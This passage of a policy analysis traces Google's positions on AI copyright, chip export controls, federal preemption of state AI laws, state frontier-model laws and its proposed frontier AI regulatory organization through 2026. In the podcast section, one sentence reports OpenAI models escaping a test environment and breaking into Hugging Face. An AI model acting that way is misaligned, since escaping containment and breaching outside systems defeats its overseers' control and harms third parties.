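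That reading is probably too broad. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about training a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Gemini doesn't compete with most of the works in its training data as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. The Third Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California.

In California, a federal judge had held that Meta's training on authors' books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that thirteen authors asked the judge in 2026 for permission to appeal, pointing out that courts had already diverged on the question. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was approved in July 2026, according to Mills, but settlements do not decide questions of law. Google's phrase "legally protected" therefore describes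 the ruling it hopes to get.

### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, at the end of Biden's presidency. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain AI models. Close allies would have faced few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would have remained shut out. Most of the world could have received only limited computing power without special authorization.

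A cloud provider rents out computing power from data centers in many countries, so it would have run into these limits wherever it built. A large US provider could obtain a general authorization, but only if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Google could no longer have expanded a data center in India or Brazil based on customer demand alone.

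Google runs one of the largest cloud businesses and sells access to Gemini through it, so it had a commercial reason to object. Its submission complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and asked for "balanced" export controls targeting "the most pertinent risks".

Besides lighter controls, Google asked the government to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adequately and modernize it, including with AI tools for monitoring supply chains and catching smugglers. It also wanted faster licensing and more work with other countries on enforcement. These requests were compatible with Google's business interests, since a better-staffed BIS would catch more smugglers and process Google's license applications sooner.

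In its 2023 white paper, Google called for "next-generation" trade controls on specific applications of AI software that governments consider security risks, and on specific entities whose support for AI research could threaten global security. Google preferred targeted controls in both years, and a rule that sorted the whole world into tiers was not targeted. But the 2023 proposal would have added restrictions, whereas in 2025 Google named none that it wanted to add.

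The security case for a broader rule is that companies can evade a narrow one. A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in a third country, or rent computing power there without importing anything. A government that licenses large chip exports to all countries is more likely to notice these arrangements. Google supported action against smuggling, but its submission did not discuss remote access, the part of the problem that most directly involves cloud providers.

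### From the Diffusion rule to the November 2026 rule

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule and would replace it. Google had promised a detailed comment by May 15, but the announcement removed most of the reason to file one, and it is unclear whether the company did.

The replacement took 18 months, during which policy loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS began reviewing exports of some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie also reported that in May BIS had to clarify that exporters still needed a license to supply a company in any country if its headquarters or parent was Chinese.

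The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion rule. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for an AI data center. Data centers that already serve such customers at that scale have 90 days to get a license.

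The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible for people in countries that may not import American chips to use them remotely. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, according to IANS's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

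The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips could be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

Google appears to have made no public statement on the rule by early December 2026, though the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Its June 2026 paper has no section on export controls. The rule gives Google much of what it wanted in 2025, since the worldwide tiers are gone and US cloud companies get preferential treatment in five growing markets. It is also closer to the controls on specific entities that Google suggested in 2023. But the preferential treatment does not exempt US cloud companies from the restriction on Chinese customers. Google will have to find out who ultimately owns the large customers of its data centers abroad, and it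 will need a license to add chips at any of those data centers that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

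## What has Google asked for since, and what became of preemption?

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule two months after Google complained about it. But by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, the subject Google most wanted to stop states from regulating.

### Preemption without a statute

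Congress first tried to preempt state AI legislation in mid-2025, when it considered a ten-year moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It eventually dropped the moratorium, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Google probably supported the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* names the company alongside Meta, several technology trade groups and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI. But the list is undated and doesn't name the measure, so its connection to the moratorium is an inference. Google's later lobbying is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported in August that Google, OpenAI and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to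 stop states from regulating AI.

The administration had published its AI Action Plan a month earlier. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfere with its own work. Neither step would override a state law. Google got more of what it wanted on testing, since the plan called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, although CSIS notes that this continued earlier US policy.

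Trump went further on December 11, 2025. He signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right, but a lawsuit can matter before any court rules on it. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI act. In May 2026, with the cases undecided, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices, which EPIC considered much weaker. (The suits may not have been the reason.)

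In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text, a 269-page draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

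This is close to the narrower of the two versions of preemption in Google's 2025 submission. But the draft also includes the federal rules that would replace the states' rules, which Google's submission did not. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

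Groups focused on AI safety objected anyway. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the present floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, and that states had already done far more on child safety. The draft's exception for laws on use and deployment should preserve many of those laws. Carson's objection is harder to answer, because under the draft no state could have responded for three years to a new danger in how companies build models.

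Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that Google was still lobbying Congress to preempt state rules at this time. A technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would also create federal powers that Google never requested. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed outside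 verifiers would assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending a model's development or deployment.

On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so this version now has the better chance there. It would do little for Google's original purpose, since states could still write stricter rules for frontier developers.

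### Three states with nearly the same law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are much lighter than SB 1047, the California bill Google fought in 2024. None of them requires developers to be able to shut a model down. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

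Those companies must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that an AI commits without supervision, or a model evading human control. The laws differ mainly as follows:

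| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
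| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |

Audits were the most contested requirement. Legislators in California and New York included them in earlier versions of their bills but later removed them. Illinois kept them, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker calling the state a "national leader in setting guardrails".

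The similarity of the three laws weakens the argument that states are creating a patchwork, at least for frontier models. OpenAI, which, like Google, asked for preemption in 2025, now calls the common template "reverse federalism" and has endorsed it as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three states will also let developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent to state law. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could therefore give developers one set of rules without overriding any of these laws, if it made the federal rules as strict.

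### How Google's regulatory organization would work

Google made its own proposal on June 25, 2026, three weeks after the House draft. Washington had become more worried about frontier models that spring. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explored reviewing such models before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had meanwhile agreed to let a Commerce Department center test its models before release, according to CSIS.

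Google suggested that federal policymakers consider a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The AI industry would fund it, and the board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A federal agency would oversee it, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. A developer such as Google would deal with the organization in roughly this order:

1. The company becomes a member by developing a frontier model. At first this could mean any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Google considers computing power a poor measure of danger, so NIST or the FARO would promptly replace the figure with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
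2. It publishes its own safety framework, with tiers of risk and the safeguards for each, protection for unreleased model weights, plans for responding to incidents and internal oversight.
3. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, it attests to the FARO that it has followed this framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risks. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive national security field, the government gets early access.
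4. Once a year, independent auditors check whether the company has kept to its framework. They work from a predefined set of documents. The company can respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finish the report, which then goes confidentially to the FARO.
5. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to submit the models themselves to independent audits.

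The annual audit in the fourth step is procedural, so its value depends on what the company has promised. If Google's framework committed it to testing whether each new Gemini model could help with biological weapons, the auditors would confirm that Google ran the test. They would have no standard for judging whether the test was too easy or the pass mark too generous until the fifth step, for which Google gave no date.

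Google also hoped that other governments would accept models the FARO had verified, an update of its 2025 idea that a model tested once at home could be sold everywhere.

### Binding rules or voluntary audits?

Google modeled the FARO on existing bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. It described these bodies as private organizations that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", subject to the supervision and "ultimate veto" of a government agency. But Walker (2026) wrote in the blog post announcing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, that the new organization could verify "independent, voluntary audits".

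These statements can be reconciled if the audits start as voluntary and become compulsory. The paper's wording suggests this, since labs "could" contract with auditors until national benchmarks exist, and the word "required" appears only for the later audits of models. FINRA's rules bind because US law obliges most brokerage firms to join and FINRA can fine or expel them. Google wrote that developers of frontier models "would become" members, but it didn't say that a statute would compel them, and it named no penalty for a false attestation or a failed audit. It is also unclear whether the FARO, or the agency with the veto, could stop a release. The American Medical Association, another of Google's examples, is a voluntary society, and state boards license doctors.

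The design still fills the largest gap in Google's earlier hub-and-spoke approach, because the FARO would be responsible for powerful general models and could write rules for them. In 2025 Google had opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on developing models, and verifying a company's safety practices before it releases a model comes fairly close to a checkpoint. Google kept its earlier approach for AI below the frontier.

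It also asked for some new federal law there. Chatbots would have to carry persistent disclaimers, avoid claiming to be people, and respond to questions about self-harm by pausing and showing crisis resources. For children, Google wanted a ban on rewards and game-like features that encourage unhealthy use. It also said Congress should require generative AI services to watermark their output, whereas in 2025 it had backed only voluntary watermarking standards. Google makes SynthID, one of the leading watermarks, so this requirement would cost it less than most companies.

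The paper's position on state law is much milder than the 2025 submission's. Google wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security and asked for a unified framework, but it did not explicitly request preemption. Shaw had reported two weeks earlier that Google was lobbying for preemption, so the change is better evidence of how Google wanted to present its case than of what it wanted from Congress.

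### What Google did in the states

Google also wrote in the paper that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting, but it did not name a bill. It can't have meant SB 1047, which it opposed. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill and does not mention an endorsement from Google. Google may have backed SB 53, the RAISE Act or another bill in letters or meetings, perhaps after amendments, but it has given readers no way to check.

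Google's trade associations took the other side in Illinois, where NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. *Cleland Declaration*, a statement for NetChoice in a court case that began in November 2024, lists Google as a member. Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* named Google as a member of both NetChoice and CCIA in December 2025. Google probably still belonged to NetChoice when the group testified against the bill the following May, though no membership list from 2026 confirms it. Google is also a member of the Chamber of Progress.

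Google's membership doesn't prove that it agreed, and NetChoice (2026) testified that its views were not necessarily those of its members. NetChoice mainly objected that the audit requirement was impossible to meet because no recognized standards, methods or certified auditors existed for frontier models. A month later, Google proposed annual audits that "well-established professional audit organizations" could perform in the near term. Google's paper answers this objection fairly well, since both its procedural audit and the Illinois one check whether a company has followed its own framework. However, the Illinois audits are compulsory, and the law has rules on publishing the reports, whereas Google would keep them confidential.

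Google was more open about its support for state bills on chatbots. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. It found that Google had voiced support for those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. A Google representative also suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing.

Like a new Oregon law, the six bills imposed duties such as reminding users that a chatbot is not human, but most exempted chatbots built into another service. Google has put its chatbot into many of its products, so it could benefit greatly from that exemption. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, with some leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, and narrowed the circumstances in which a company must treat a user as a child.

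Critics suspected that the industry had supplied the bills' text. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or any role in drafting them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in its work with lawmakers. The evidence shows that Google supported these bills and tried to amend at least one, but not who wrote them.

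### Can an industry body regulate the industry?

Walker defended the FARO in July on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, shortly after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked why Google was not proposing something more drastic, such as a kill switch. Walker answered that the organization would complement classified testing by government agencies and national laboratories (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He argued that a rule written into law can stay fixed for years while models advance every few months, and that a privately funded body could pay computer scientists market salaries.

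These are good reasons to put technical experts in charge of the standards, but weaker reasons to give the companies board seats, because Congress could fund an independent agency through a levy on developers and let it pay the same salaries. Frazier raised the worry that Google was building a "regulatory moat" without enough public oversight. Walker said such questions were the right ones to ask and that designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he offered no specific safeguard.

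In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, thought that Google had identified real weaknesses in the present system. But the companies would provide the FARO's money and much of its knowledge while sitting on its board. Google wanted that board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make a justified delay look like a threat to the country. Gondwe wanted a majority of directors to represent the public interest, legally required funding with an independent administrator, published summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the FARO and the companies. None of these changes would reduce the speed or expertise that Walker was defending.

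Gondwe's broader criticism is that Google sorts harms in a way that suits it. It assigns cyberattacks and biological weapons to a new institution and leaves the effects of everyday AI to laws that require a specific act, an injured person and a responsible party. A local newspaper may lose readers because search engines and chatbots, including Google's, summarize its reporting, even if no one has clearly copied an article. Google has asked for new rules on chatbots and watermarks, so it doesn't leave everything below the frontier to existing law, but those rules wouldn't help the newspaper.

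### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Google has since accepted a version of outside auditing without a FARO. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so Google will have to choose an auditor up to a month before those standards exist. NetChoice had called much the same difficulty insurmountable in Illinois.

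Google did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Meta and the US government also stayed out, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google's absence is weak evidence that it objects to outside scrutiny, since it accepted a commitment in Washington with a firmer date.
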